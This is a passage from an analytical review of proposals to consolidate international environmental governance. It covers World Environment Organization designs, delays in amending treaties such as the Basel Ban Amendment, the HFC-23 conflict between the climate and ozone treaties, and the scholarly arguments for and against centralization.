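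The Global Environment Agency is at the other extreme. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl (2021) designed it in *Towards a Global Environment Agency*, written for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish foundation that works on global risks. The agency would grow out of UNEP but would be neither a programme nor a specialized agency. The UN Environment Assembly would gain the power to pass binding laws by majority vote in defined areas, and an environmental court would have binding jurisdiction. As a first step, the Assembly could let a large majority override a single dissenter.

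The agency would cluster closely related treaties and later merge them completely, including their texts, reporting duties and enforcement bodies. The treaties' secretariats would come under the agency but would not have to move to one city straight away. It would also bring together the administration of the main scientific assessments, including those of the climate and biodiversity panels. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl suggest testing parts of the plan on climate change first. They accept that the agency's full authority would ultimately need a constitutional convention or a revision of the UN Charter. Any one of the five permanent members of the Security Council could then refuse to ratify, the same obstacle that made Biermann and Simonis give up on hierarchy.

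| Design | Treaties that move | Who decides | Who pays | Main new powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennan's agency | None at first | Scientific institutions from the founding states | The founding states | Advice, and later enforcement outside national territory |
| Esty's Global Environmental Organization | Existing treaties, brought into one system | Member states, by unanimity | Esty's article names no source | Regulation of cross-border pollution |
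| Biermann and Simonis's organization | Secretariats of the larger treaties | North and South, with equal weight | Member states, plus charges such as one on air travel | Control of environmental funds, public reports on states |
| Whalley and Zissimos's forum | None | The parties to each deal | Whoever buys an environmental commitment | Holding payments and checking compliance |
| UNEO | None | All members, in a plenary body | Members, through dues, voluntary payments or both | Adopting treaties, choosing its own head |
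| Clustering | None, though treaties share staff, meetings or procedures | Each COP | The parties to each treaty | None |
| Global Environment Agency | Related treaties first, others over time | The UN Environment Assembly, by majority | Independent global sources | Binding law and a court |

### From UNEP to a specialized agency

To become an agency, UNEP would first need a founding treaty. Before the 2012 Rio conference, UNEP sketched the likely route, using the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) as a precedent. The conference would ask the UN Secretary-General and UNEP's head for draft statutes. Governments would negotiate the draft and send it to the General Assembly, which would invite them to a further meeting to establish the agency.

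Each state would then sign the treaty and approve it under its own constitution, in many countries by a vote in parliament. It would then deposit a formal document of acceptance, usually with the Secretary-General. The founding treaty would set the number of acceptances required for it to enter into force. States that stayed out would have no obligations to the agency and no vote in it. Biermann and Simonis counted this as an advantage, because the organization could start without the United States or China.

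The agency would also need an agreement with the UN. Under Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter, it would negotiate the terms with the Economic and Social Council, and the General Assembly would approve them. These agreements have no standard text, so governments could tie an environmental agency closely to the rest of the UN or leave it fairly independent.

For the takeover of UNEP itself, UNEP's brief suggests copying Article 72 of the WHO Constitution, which lets the World Health Assembly take over another body's functions, resources and obligations by a two-thirds vote. The article applies only where an international agreement or an arrangement acceptable to both bodies provides for the transfer. A similar clause would let the new agency receive UNEP's staff, property and money, but it could not force the General Assembly to hand them over. If many states had not yet joined the agency, their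 delegates in the General Assembly might well prefer to keep UNEP running, which would leave the world with two environmental organizations.

Olsen and Elder (2011), in *Strengthening international environmental governance by two-phased reform of UNEP*, considered giving UNEP universal membership first and agency status later. Governments completed the first stage by resolution in 2012–13, but the second requires a treaty.

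None of these steps changes an environmental treaty. To move a treaty's secretariat, the agency would need the consent of that treaty's COP, and how hard this is depends on the treaty's wording. Under the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants, the COP can transfer secretariat functions from UNEP to another organization by a three-fourths vote. Under Article XII of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, UNEP's Executive Director provides the secretariat, so a transfer might need an amendment. Abolishing a COP and giving its powers to another body would almost certainly need an amendment, because the treaty creates the COP.

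### When only some parties accept

An amendment normally binds only the states that accept it, a rule codified in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The old text still applies between a state that has accepted the amendment and one that has not.

If a treaty has 180 parties and 140 of them accept an amendment that gives the COP's powers to a new world organization, the 40 that did not accept it keep their rights under the old treaty, including the right to a COP. The 140 still have obligations to the 40 under that treaty, so they would have to send delegates to both the old COP and the new organization. Someone would also have to pay for the old secretariat. The merger would therefore increase the number of meetings until the remaining 40 accepted the amendment.

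The 140 countries could all withdraw from the old treaty to force a decision, but they would lose whatever the other 40 had promised them under it. For a treaty on trade in endangered species, those 40 might include the countries where the animals live.

The WTO largely avoided this problem by requiring each member to accept its main agreements as a package. Biermann and Simonis doubted that this would work for the environment because they thought governments would not value WEO membership enough to ratify treaties they disliked, and might stay out of the organization instead. Countries can lose access to export markets by staying out of the WTO, but they do not have to join a climate treaty to benefit when others cut their emissions.

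Treaty amendments usually bind only the states that accept them, but an amendment to the UN Charter binds every UN member once enough of them have ratified it. If a Global Environment Agency were created by Charter amendment, no UN member could stay outside it. However, all five permanent members of the Security Council would first have to ratify the amendment.

### The Basel Ban Amendment

An amendment to a treaty can take decades to enter into force after governments adopt it. The Basel Convention controls the movement of hazardous waste between countries. In 1995 its Conference of the Parties adopted the Ban Amendment, which forbids EU and OECD members and Liechtenstein to export such waste to countries outside that group.

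Under the convention's Article 17, as reproduced by the legal database i-law, parties must seek consensus on an amendment and may adopt it by a three-fourths vote only as a last resort. Three fourths of the parties must then ratify it, but Article 17 does not make clear which parties count towards the total. For the amendment that the COP adopted on 22 September 1995, the total could be the 87 states that were parties on that date or all the states that were parties at the time of counting.

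The UN's lawyers chose the second reading in March 2004. In advice published by the Basel Convention secretariat, they explained that the Secretary-General counts current parties whenever a treaty is silent or ambiguous. The convention then had 159 parties, so the amendment needed 120 ratifications, a number the lawyers said would have to be recalculated each time another state joined. Countries that joined the convention without ratifying the amendment therefore made it harder to bring the ban into force.

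The lawyers also said that the parties could settle the meaning themselves, which the parties did in 2011. Their decision, reproduced in the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of the Ban Amendment*, based the count on those that were parties in 1995. The amendment therefore needed ratification by three fourths of those 87 parties, or 66. According to the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts to prevent waste dumping* (2019), Croatia's ratification met the threshold. Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries* (2019) dates that ratification to 6 September 2019. The amendment entered into force 90 days later, on 5 December, more than 24 years after its adoption.

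Even this depended on a favourable ruling about how to count ratifications. By 2019 the convention had 187 parties, so the lawyers' method would have required 141 ratifications. Agence Europe counted 97, including those of states that had joined after 1995. InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties, lists 104 parties to the amendment, which would still be too few. The ban also binds only the states that have ratified it, which in 2019 did not include Canada, Japan, Australia, India or Brazil.

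The Ban Amendment is an extreme case, because some countries opposed it for restricting a profitable trade. Many amendments take effect sooner, and governments can help by requiring only a small number of ratifications. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which covers a group of greenhouse gases, needed only 20 ratifications and took effect in January 2019, a little over two years after its adoption.

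But even uncontroversial amendments can be slow to take effect. In 2001 the parties to the Espoo Convention on environmental impact assessment, most of them European, agreed to open it to countries outside their region. The amendment changed an institution, as a merger would, and restricted nobody's trade, yet it did not enter into force until 2014. Ratification takes parliamentary time, and few legislators will prioritize an amendment about treaty membership.

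### Ten treaties at once

A merger of ten treaties is complete only when the last amendment enters into force. If governments adopted all ten amendments in 2027 and one took 24 years to enter into force, as the Basel ban did, the merwould finish in 2051. Until then, the new organization would run some of the treaties and the old COPs would run the rest.

Delays become more likely as the number of treaties grows. As an illustration, suppose that ten treaties must be amended and that each amendment has an independent 90 per cent chance of entering into force within ten years. The chance that all ten do so is about 35 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, it is about 11 per cent. Assuming independence is too pessimistic, because a parliament that approves one amendment will often approve the others in the same vote. But a government that dislikes the whole project will also hold back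 all ten, so bundling the amendments can cause delays as well as prevent them.

Each amendment could enter into force with a different group of states accepting it. If ten treaties had the same 180 parties and a three-fourths threshold, each amendment would need 135 acceptances and could leave out 45 states. If the same 45 states rejected every amendment, the other 135 would be in the fully merged system. But if a different 45 rejected each of just four amendments, no state would have accepted all ten, since four times 45 is 180. The real outcome would fall between these cases, probably nearer the first, because the same governments would often be reluctant.

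The treaties also have different parties, which makes a merger harder. A state cannot ratify an amendment to a treaty it never joined, so the new organization would need separate lists of who may vote on which rules and who pays for which work. The result would look much like the separate conferences of the parties (COPs) that the merger was supposed to replace.

The Basel parties' solution to their counting problem would not carry over either. They adopted their 2011 interpretation "without prejudice to any other multilateral environmental agreement", so each of the ten COPs might have to settle its own threshold. Where a treaty was unclear and its parties could not agree, the UN's lawyers would presumably go back to counting current members. This would matter less than it did for Basel, because few states have yet to join most of the big treaties, whereas Basel's membership more than doubled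 between 1995 and 2019.

The designs that would merge treaties mostly leave the merging for later. Biermann wanted to wait about a decade before integrating them, and Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl speak of an "inevitably painful process" but give no timetable. Clustering can start sooner because a COP can usually agree to share staff, meetings or reporting forms by an ordinary decision, which no parliament has to ratify.

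## What problems would consolidation solve?

A full merger could take decades, so it makes sense only for problems that quicker steps cannot fix. Advocates of consolidation cite four problems that have different causes, though they tend to present them as one. Some treaties undermine others. Governments file similar reports and attend similar meetings under many treaties, and small countries cannot keep up. Some kinds of harm fall outside every treaty. No environmental body has influence comparable to the WTO's.

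The first claim has the best evidence, and much of that evidence comes from a long dispute over refrigerant gases.

### How the ozone and climate treaties collided

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but do trap heat. A tonne of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, warms the climate about 1,300 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on industrialized countries' emissions of a group of greenhouse gases that included HFCs. Companies were therefore complying with one treaty by switching to gases that the other was meant to limit.

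Replacing CFCs with HFCs slowed warming overall, because CFCs are also greenhouse gases and the main ones are several times as powerful as HFC-134a. But demand for refrigeration and air conditioning was growing quickly, and rising HFC use threatened to cancel much of that gain.

HFC-23 caused a different problem. It is a waste gas from the manufacture of HCFC-22, a refrigerant that the Montreal Protocol also phases out, though more slowly than CFCs. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a factory in a developing country could earn credits by cutting its emissions and sell those credits to buyers in rich countries, which counted them towards their own targets. Because HFC-23 traps so much heat, destroying one tonne earned as many credits as preventing 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions.

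Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of the refrigerant HCFC-22 and, as waste, 300 tonnes of HFC-23. Burning the HFC-23 costs very little and earns the plant about 3.5 million credits, worth €35 million at €10 each. *Subsidies for super greenhouse gas manufacture must be eliminated*, a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, notes that many manufacturers could earn more from the credits than from the HCFC-22. This gave them a reason to make more refrigerant than customers wanted and to let the process produce more waste.

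The CDM had safeguards against this, but they failed. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, used data from the registered projects and found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. A response, *Perverse incentives under the CDM: a comment*, calls this evidence compelling. It is unusually good evidence for this debate because it compares the plants' output with and without the incentive.

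Buyers had spent more than $5 billion on these credits by 2010, according to Inside Climate News' *China, India Opposed To Closing $5 Billion Loophole in Kyoto Treaty* (2010). The payments also worked against the ozone treaty. *The Curious Case of HFC-23*, by the American environmental group NRDC, explains that they subsidized HCFC-22 and lowered its price, which gave makers of air conditioners less reason to switch to safer chemicals. The net effect on the climate is harder to establish. Munnings, Leard and Bento point out that some of the CDM's crediting rules were conservative, so the result depends on whether projects received too many or too few credits overall.

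### Would one organization have acted sooner?

Experts had anticipated the conflict. In May 1999 the climate panel and the ozone treaty's technology panel met to discuss limiting HFC emissions. At that meeting, Mégie's *The scientific interlinks between the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols* (1999) discussed how measures under one treaty might interfere with the other. *Inter-linkages between the Ozone and Climate Change Conventions* (2002), a joint report by the United Nations University and UNEP, examined the links again. *Implications of the CDM on other Conventions* (Schneider, Graichen and Matz, 2005), written for the German research institute Öko-Institut, studied how HFC-23 credits would affect other treaties.

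The CDM suspended the credits only in 2010, while it reviewed its rules, and the European Union barred them from its carbon market only in 2013. China and India, home to most of the 19 factories involved, had opposed closing the loophole.

The HFCs used as refrigerants took longer to control. They do not damage ozone, but from 2009 some governments proposed controlling them under the Montreal Protocol because its experts and fund already dealt with the industries concerned. Global Issues' *Treaty That Saved the Ozone May Worsen Climate Change* (2012) reports that India, China and Brazil blocked the amendment for the fourth year running, arguing that HFCs were a climate problem and belonged under Kyoto. This suited them, since Kyoto set no emission limits for developing countries. The amendment would have helped to avoid the equivalent of 100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050.

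Governments finally agreed on the Kigali Amendment in October 2016. It requires them to cut HFC production and consumption by more than 80 per cent over about three decades. Developing countries start later and can get help from the ozone fund. The amendment also requires factories to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, which the CDM had paid them to do.

A single organization would probably have fixed the HFC-23 credits a few years earlier. The same staff would have been responsible for both the credits and the phase-out of HCFC-22, and could have put the conflict before one governing body. It's much less clear that a merger would have led to an earlier HFC agreement. Chatham House, a London policy institute, held a workshop on HFCs in April 2014 and identified the main obstacles as fairness between rich and poor countries, the availability of substitutes, money for developing countries,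 and the legal relationship between the two regimes. Political will underlay all of these. A merger would have dealt directly only with the legal relationship. India and China could still have voted against the proposal, even if they could no longer have said it was in the wrong forum.

Even this modest gain would have required an organization that took decisions for both treaties. A United Nations Environment Organization would have kept the treaties legally separate, so the argument about forums would have continued. The eventual remedy needed no merger and was close to what NRDC's *Making Climate Change and Ozone Treaties Work Together to Curb HFC-23* had proposed, which was to combine reform of the credits with action under the Montreal Protocol and national rules.

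### When does fragmentation do harm?

One case cannot show how often separate treaties conflict. Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009) argue in *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* that every policy field is fragmented to some degree and that the kind of fragmentation matters. They distinguish three kinds by how closely the institutions are connected, whether their basic rules conflict, and whether the important countries support the same institutions.

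| Type | Institutions | Basic rules | Main countries | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergistic | One core institution, with the others closely tied to it | Integrated | All support the same institutions | The ozone convention, its protocol and amendments |
| Cooperative | A core institution, with others loosely tied to it | Not in conflict | Some stay outside but cooperate | The climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States did not ratify |
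| Conflictive | Largely unrelated | In conflict | Support rival institutions | The biodiversity convention and the WTO's agreement on intellectual property |

In the last example, the WTO agreement strengthens patents, while the biodiversity convention affirms each country's rights over its own plants and animals. Governments negotiated the two partly in parallel, with rich and poor countries bitterly divided. The convention's rules on sharing the benefits of genetic resources were vague, and each side then signed further agreements that favoured its own position.

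The typology applies to fields such as ozone or climate, so it classifies relations within each regime better than the HFC conflict between them. It also shows the limits of a WEO. Its conflictive example involves a trade treaty that no WEO would absorb. Within the climate field, Biermann and colleagues found that governments had created some rival arrangements on purpose. The United States backed the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate as an alternative to the Kyoto Protocol, which was already in force. Governments that want an alternative to a WEO could do the same.

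The same article reviews economic models in which fragmented climate policy costs more because the countries that take part must each make deeper cuts. For example, suppose ten identical countries must together cut emissions by 100 units, and each country's cost is the square of its cut. If all ten take part, each cuts 10 units and the total cost is 1,000. If only five take part, each cuts 20 units and the total is 2,000. But the extra cost comes from countries staying out, and combining several treaties in one organization does not make those countries join.

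Kim (2013), in *The emergent network structure of the multilateral environmental agreement system*, tried to measure fragmentation directly. Kim collected 747 agreements concluded between 1857 and 2012 and found 1,001 citations between them. Agreements linked by citations, either directly or through other agreements, form a group. In 1975 there were 252 agreements in 128 groups, the largest of which had 14 members. By 2012 the largest group had 421 members, or 56 per cent of all the agreements, and any two of them were on average fewer than five citations apart. Another 152 agreements had no links. By this measure the agreements were most fragmented in 1975 and have since become more connected without anyone merging them.

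This corrects the view that treaties ignore one another, but it shows little about whether they work well together. Kim warns that citations are symbolic links, which need not reflect what governments do in practice. For example, the climate convention's preamble cites both the ozone convention and the Montreal Protocol, so the treaties counted as connected throughout the HFC dispute.

*The potential negative impact of the UNFCCC* (Adipudi, Kim and Biermann, 2025) examines 182 reports that 25 industrialized countries submitted under the climate convention between 1994 and 2023. Across 712 climate policies, it identifies 718 risks of "problem-shifting", in which a policy eases one problem by creating another, often in a different sector or a poorer country. This suggests that the HFC case was far from unique. But the study counts risks rather than damage, and many of the risks arise from national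 policies that no treaty secretariat controls. An organization would have to review those policies to catch the risks, whether or not it had merged any treaties.

Kim also co-wrote an article on the other side of the debate. *Too Complex to Fail* (Morin and Kim, 2025) suggests that the absence of a WEO may be fortunate, because a complex system copes better when a leading state withdraws.

### Reports and small delegations

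The UN inventory of more than 40 reporting mechanisms, which Stiell described in June 2026, is the best evidence of a reporting burden. Stiell told the United Nations meeting that governments constantly complain about the load and that some reporting could be simplified or combined. But the number of mechanisms doesn't show how much work each country does. No country has to use all of them, since some belong to treaties it has not joined, and some reports take far longer than others. It would be better to measure the hours that officials in, say, ten countries spend on each report, and the share of questions they have already answered elsewhere.

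Advocates usually claim savings without demonstrating them. In *UN80*, Dodds and Spence list ten benefits of clustering treaties, including lower operating costs and common reporting formats, without quantifying them, though they do offer the chemicals conventions as proof that clustering works.

The wider UN has some figures for shared services. The deputy head of the UN Office for Project Services, which sells such services, told the same United Nations briefing that hiring someone on a non-staff contract can cost up to 80 per cent less through a shared provider than in-house. Catherine Pollard, the UN's head of management, put administrative and operational functions at 12 per cent of UN spending and said that savings there would not make up for falling income. If shared services cut these costs by a quarter, the UN would save 3 per cent of its spending, while its revenue is set to fall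 by 21 per cent between 2024 and 2027.

Small countries have few negotiators. A delegation of three can follow only three negotiations at once, however many treaties are under discussion. Participation is unequal even within a single treaty. Researchers at ENSURED, a European project on global governance, name this as one of four main challenges at the climate COPs. At the climate conferences of 2007 and 2008, governments discussed dozens of agenda items in more than 30 contact groups and informal negotiations, so a small delegation would have missed most of them.

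Joint meetings could therefore help or hurt. Holding several COPs back to back saves flights and lets the same official attend all of them. Holding them at the same time saves days, but the official has to choose which to attend. The workload also stays high, since governments took 56 decisions at the 2025 meetings of the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions (Kosolapova, Allan and colleagues, *State of Global Environmental Governance 2025*, 2026).

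### Gaps, and weakness beside the WTO

In principle, a world organization could take up any environmental problem without waiting for governments to set up a new negotiation. Plastic pollution is a good test, since no global treaty covers it as a whole. Governments have been negotiating one but had not reached agreement by February 2026. Rolph Payet, the head of the three chemicals conventions, writes in a foreword to the report by Kosolapova and colleagues that the hardest issues are the life cycle of plastics and the chemicals in them. These are disagreements about what to regulate, and the same governments would have brought them to a WEO.

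In *Nature* in 2025, Kim and Peter Bridgewater linked the collapse of the plastics talks to wider faults in environmental law and suggested a global scientific body that could issue binding recommendations to treaties. Critics called this "wrong-headed" in a letter that appears in Briefly's *International environmental treaties cannot be reformed through rational design*. Governments filled a different gap without a central organization when they completed negotiations in 2025 on a new scientific panel for chemicals, waste and pollution, alongside the existing panels for climate and biodiversity.

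The comparison with the WTO is partly about enforcement. A WTO member that wins a trade dispute may eventually retaliate with tariffs, while environmental treaties mostly rely on reporting, advice and pressure. A government might therefore hesitate to restrict trade for environmental reasons if it fears losing a WTO case. In their article on policy integration, Biermann and colleagues argue that a larger environmental organization would be a more equal partner for bodies like the WTO. They also think environmental work suffers inside organizations with other priorities. For example, the environment division of the International Maritime Organization tends to share the wider organization's concern for unhindered shipping.

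This is plausible, but they offer no estimate of how much a stronger organization would change. More status would not give it the power to impose tariffs, and governments can protect environmental treaties more directly. In 1992, the United States, Canada and Mexico included one article in the North American Free Trade Agreement that gave obligations under certain named environmental treaties priority over the agreement if the two conflicted.

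### Which problems need a merger?

Few of these problems need a legal merger, and for most of them nobody has measured how much the present arrangements cost.

| Problem | Evidence | Smallest step likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties that work against each other | Measured for HFC-23 credits, mostly listed as risks elsewhere | Joint review before a COP adopts new rules |
| One COP blocks action because the matter "belongs" to another | The HFC dispute | One body that decides for both treaties |
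| Duplicate reports | A count of mechanisms, with no estimate of cost | Common forms and deadlines |
| Duplicate office work | Some UN-wide cost figures | Shared services |
| Small delegations | Documented at climate COPs | Fewer meetings, held one after another |
| Gaps | Examples such as plastics | Agreement among governments on what to regulate |
| Weakness beside the WTO | Mostly argument | Clauses in trade agreements, perhaps a UN agency |

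The second problem in the table is the strongest argument for a merger, but a merged body would help only if it could act without the consent of the countries blocking action. Most WEO designs do not give the body that power.

The leaders of the UN80 environmental work take a similar view of most of the other problems. Andersen told the United Nations meeting that the challenge was weak alignment among institutions, not a lack of them. Besides moving the mercury convention, she suggested consolidating the biodiversity treaties, because governments already share a global biodiversity framework. Dodds and Spence would go further and eventually cluster the climate and ozone conventions. Those two regimes have the best-documented conflict, but the UN's plan would keep them separate because it excludes the climate convention from consolidation.

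## Why might one organization work worse than many?

Several scholars think separate treaties are usually the better arrangement, though the HFC dispute may make it seem odd to keep the climate and ozone treaties apart. In 2005 Biermann and Steffen Bauer, a political scientist who has studied UNEP's staff, edited *A World Environment Organization*, a volume with three chapters for the idea and three against. Some critics think a WEO would achieve too little to be worth the trouble, and others think it would do damage. Most of their objections apply only to some designs.

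### Political will

Adil Najam, a scholar of environmental diplomacy, published a case against a new organization in 2003 and wrote one of the critical chapters in the 2005 volume. He argues that environmental treaties fall short mainly because governments do not want to pay for them or carry them out. A WEO would have the same governments as members, and reorganizing the UN would not make them more willing. In his view, reformers have mistaken a lack of political will for a fault in organization, and their efforts distract from more urgent problems.

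Hanschel makes a similar argument about the climate talks and adds that governments can present reform as progress, since they often find it easier to agree on procedures than on who should pay. At the 2012 Rio conference, about half of the agenda was about institutions. Hanschel concedes that nobody knows whether this focus prevented a better deal on substance. Governments that did not want to share the costs of environmental protection could have avoided the subject in other ways.

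Organizational change can be worthwhile even if it is "neither necessary, nor sufficient", as Najam's chapter title calls it. Towns are right to have fire brigades, although a brigade is neither necessary nor sufficient for putting out a fire. Biermann presented a UN environment organization as a building block rather than a "silver bullet", which concedes that it would not be sufficient.

The main question is whether an organization can change what governments are willing to do. Biermann and Simonis think it can. They cite the political scientist Marc Levy, whose work on Europe's clean-air regime showed that clear comparisons between countries could prompt political initiatives in those that lagged behind. They wanted a WEO to publish such comparisons for the whole world. This is a good reply to the claim that political will is fixed, but Levy studied a regime for a single problem, so his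 work does not show that governments need a world organization to benefit from such comparisons.

The HFC-23 credits are also a problem for Najam's argument, because poor coordination between the treaties helped to create the loophole that a lack of will then kept open.

Najam later accepted that the system had organizational faults. In *Global Environmental Governance* (2006), Najam, Papa and Taiyab wrote that the system had outgrown its original design, though they preferred to work with the existing bodies. By then Najam disagreed with Biermann mostly about the remedy. Oran Young, another scholar of environmental institutions, warned in *The Architecture of Global Environmental Governance* (2008) against choosing an organization's form before deciding what it should do. Young agreed that UNEP had weaknesses but thought reorganizing it was no substitute for changing the underlying rules,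 such as those on who may use an ecosystem and how.

### Does an organization add anything?

Oberthür and Gehring make the most systematic case against a WEO in *Reforming International Environmental Governance* (2004). They argue that an international institution governs by helping its members make decisions together and then checking that they carry them out. Treaty regimes do this just as well as formal organizations, since both have rules, regular meetings and staff. An organization can also sign contracts in its own name, but this does not help its members agree. In an earlier German article, *Was bringt eine Weltumweltorganisation?* (2000), Gehring and Oberthür argued that important environmental regimes had already become organizations.

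If this is right, a reform will matter only if it changes how states decide or which subjects they decide together. Oberthür and Gehring test three models of a WEO against this standard:

- An umbrella like the UN would leave each treaty's subject and procedures as they are. It might save some money on secretariats, but it would be largely symbolic.
- An organization like the WTO would merge the COPs into "world environment rounds", in which governments bargained over many problems at once. This would change a great deal, mostly for the worse.
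- An organization like the European Union would also take many decisions by majority vote and delegate others to independent bodies. This could work well, but governments would not agree to it.

They conclude that a WEO cannot be realistic, significant and beneficial all at once.

One of Oberthür and Gehring's examples, that turning the GATT into the WTO did not make it much better at governing trade, is weaker than they suggest. The same agreements changed how governments settled trade disputes. A government that lost a case could previously block the ruling, but under the new system a ruling stood unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. Oberthür and Gehring could reply that the procedure made the difference, not the organization, and they would probably be right. Yet governments adopted the two together, and founding an organization may be one of the few occasions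 when they are willing to rewrite their procedures.

Biermann and colleagues replied in 2009 by separating three things that the debate often confuses: a set of rules, the states that act together under it, and the staff who serve them. The MARPOL convention, for example, contains the rules on pollution from ships. The members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) agree on more specific standards, and the IMO's secretariat helps prepare and carry out new policies. Biermann and colleagues cite case studies in which such staffs influenced what governments knew, what rules they adopted and what happened in practice. A few had a decisive influence in some phases of policy-making.

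The critics' theory has a gap because it gives secretariats almost no weight. If staff matter, a WEO with more and better staff could improve results even under the same voting rules. But separate treaties have their own staff too, and the case studies do not show that one large staff would achieve more than several small ones.

### Two treaties and three states

The argument against "world environment rounds" is about bargaining. The economists Whalley and Zissimos, who proposed a forum for environmental deals, thought a wider agenda would help because a country could give way on one issue in return for a gain on another. Oberthür and Gehring accept this only where interests are complementary, meaning that countries that lose on one issue gain enough on another to compensate.

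The table shows why this condition matters. It uses made-up numbers for three states, A, B and C, negotiating a chemicals treaty and a wetlands treaty. Each number is what a state gains or loses compared with having no treaty. Every state has a veto and uses it against any proposal that would leave it worse off.

| Case | Proposal | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals treaty alone | +6 | −2 | +3 | B vetoes it |
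| 1 | Wetlands treaty alone | −2 | +5 | +1 | A vetoes it |
| 1 | Both as a package | +4 | +3 | +4 | All accept |
| 2 | Chemicals treaty alone | +3 | +2 | +1 | All accept |
| 2 | Wetlands treaty alone | +4 | +2 | −5 | C vetoes it |
| 2 | Both as a package | +7 | +4 | −4 | C vetoes both |

In case 1, separate talks produce nothing, while the package produces two treaties and leaves every state better off. In case 2, separate talks produce the chemicals treaty, but the package produces nothing, because C's objection to the wetlands treaty blocks the chemicals treaty too. The negotiators could save the chemicals treaty by splitting the package, but that would mean returning to separate treaties.

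A and B might try to pressure C by refusing to sign the chemicals treaty without the wetlands one. But if they carried out this threat, A would lose 3 and B would lose 2, while C would lose only 1. C would also still prefer no treaties to a package that leaves it 4 worse off. Oberthür and Gehring similarly argue that supporters of the ozone layer could not credibly threaten to stop protecting it unless the United States cut its greenhouse gases, since they would harm themselves at least as much. Trade sanctions are a more credible threat, but the ozone treaty and CITES already allow them for non-compliance, so a WEO would add little.

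Paying C would be a better way to win it over. A and B gain 6 between them from the wetlands treaty, so they could pay C slightly more than the 5 it would lose and still come out ahead. This requires a fund, like the one the Montreal Protocol has, but not a merger.

Oberthür and Gehring thought that real environmental talks rarely looked like case 1. When they wrote, the United States was reluctant on most global environmental issues, so it had few gains to accept in exchange for concessions. This became less true, and other countries sometimes did the blocking, as India, China and Brazil did in the HFC dispute. Oberthür and Gehring allowed for such changes but expected them to be temporary. Nobody seems to have counted how often each pattern occurs across the main treaties, and without such a count the example shows only that packages can either help or hinder agreement.

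Critics of a World Environment Organization also worried about the complexity of broad negotiations. The Uruguay Round of trade talks took about eight years, and the UN conference on the law of the sea took nine. These are weak examples, because both eventually produced broad agreements, and narrower talks can stall too, as those on plastics have. The more persuasive point is that negotiators in small groups on technical subjects tend to rely more on evidence and less on bargaining power. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels had no formal decision-making power, but they significantly influenced the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals.

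### Majority votes

Majority voting would remove C's veto. In case 2, A and B could then adopt both treaties and bind C to them, leaving C with a net loss of 4. If C could leave the organization, it would, giving up the 1 it gained from the chemicals treaty, or less if it still benefited from cleaner air or water that A and B produced.

The European Union can outvote its members on environmental rules partly because they would lose access to its single market if they left. If that access were worth 10 to C, C would stay, since it would still be 6 better off overall. A WEO would have nothing similar to offer unless governments tied it to trade, which would make it a much broader organization.

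States accept majority votes on narrow questions. Parties to the ozone treaty can tighten existing controls by a qualified majority, and parties to CITES decide by majority which species to list. A government can tolerate losing some of these votes if the treaty as a whole still benefits it. A merger could put these arrangements at risk, because all the founders would have to accept the new organization's voting rules, and they might insist on consensus. Esty's 1994 design required unanimity, which would have made ozone controls harder to tighten.

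### The labour and shipping examples

Advocates of a WEO often reply that other organizations already administer many treaties. In *Global Environmental Governance Reform* (2018), a review of the debate, Nyekwere repeats their point that the International Labour Organization (ILO) serves all its conventions without a separate secretariat for each. The International Maritime Organization does much the same for shipping. Biermann and Simonis suggested the ILO as a model for preparing new environmental treaties.

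Oberthür and Gehring think labour differs from the environment. Many labour conventions are too minor for governments to have created a separate conference and supervisory system for each, so having one organization made them possible. Governments care enough about the main environmental problems to set up a body for each, and these bodies cost little compared with changing how countries produce energy or use land. This explains why governments chose separate bodies, but it does not show that they should keep paying for duplicate ones.

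The ILO example answers the claim that one organization cannot handle many treaties, but not the argument about packages, because the ILO does not bundle its conventions. A country can ratify a convention on child labour and reject one on working hours. Biermann's later plan for treaty-making committees could work similarly. It would save the chemicals treaty in case 2 but lose the bargain that made both treaties possible in case 1.

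### The costs of centralizing

In 2000 the French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, called for a world organization to create and enforce environmental regulations. Calestous Juma, a former head of the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, replied in the *Financial Times* that July. *Stunting Green Progress* argued that environmental problems differ too much for one body to manage. Methods for limiting global warming, for instance, are of little use for protecting endangered species. Because environmental damage comes from every part of the economy, a body responsible for all of it would have to cover almost every human activity and would be too cumbersome to work.

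Juma also thought that advocates had misunderstood why treaties lack enforcement. Governments cannot agree on how enforcement should work, and many do not enforce their own environmental laws at home. Developing countries, which already distrusted the conditions that came with World Bank loans, feared that a new agency would bring more of them. A new headquarters would not solve these problems. In a longer article that November, *The Perils of Centralizing Global Environmental Governance* (2000), Juma added that a new organization would become another layer on top of the existing ones instead of replacing them.

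The argument that the problems are too varied for one organization would also count against WHO, which deals with infectious disease, smoking and road injuries. These have little in common, and WHO employs different specialists for each. The warning that a new organization would add an extra layer is stronger, because governments that rejected the change could keep the old bodies running.

Biermann's plan in *The Emerging Debate on the Need for a World Environment Organization* answers part of Juma's objection, because it would leave the treaties alone at first and keep the specialists where they were. Biermann and Simonis also pointed out that governments created environment ministries in the 1970s and 1980s to give the subject more weight. Nyekwere makes a version of this argument, comparing the present UN system to a country that has abolished its environment ministry and handed the work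 to the ministries of agriculture, energy and trade.

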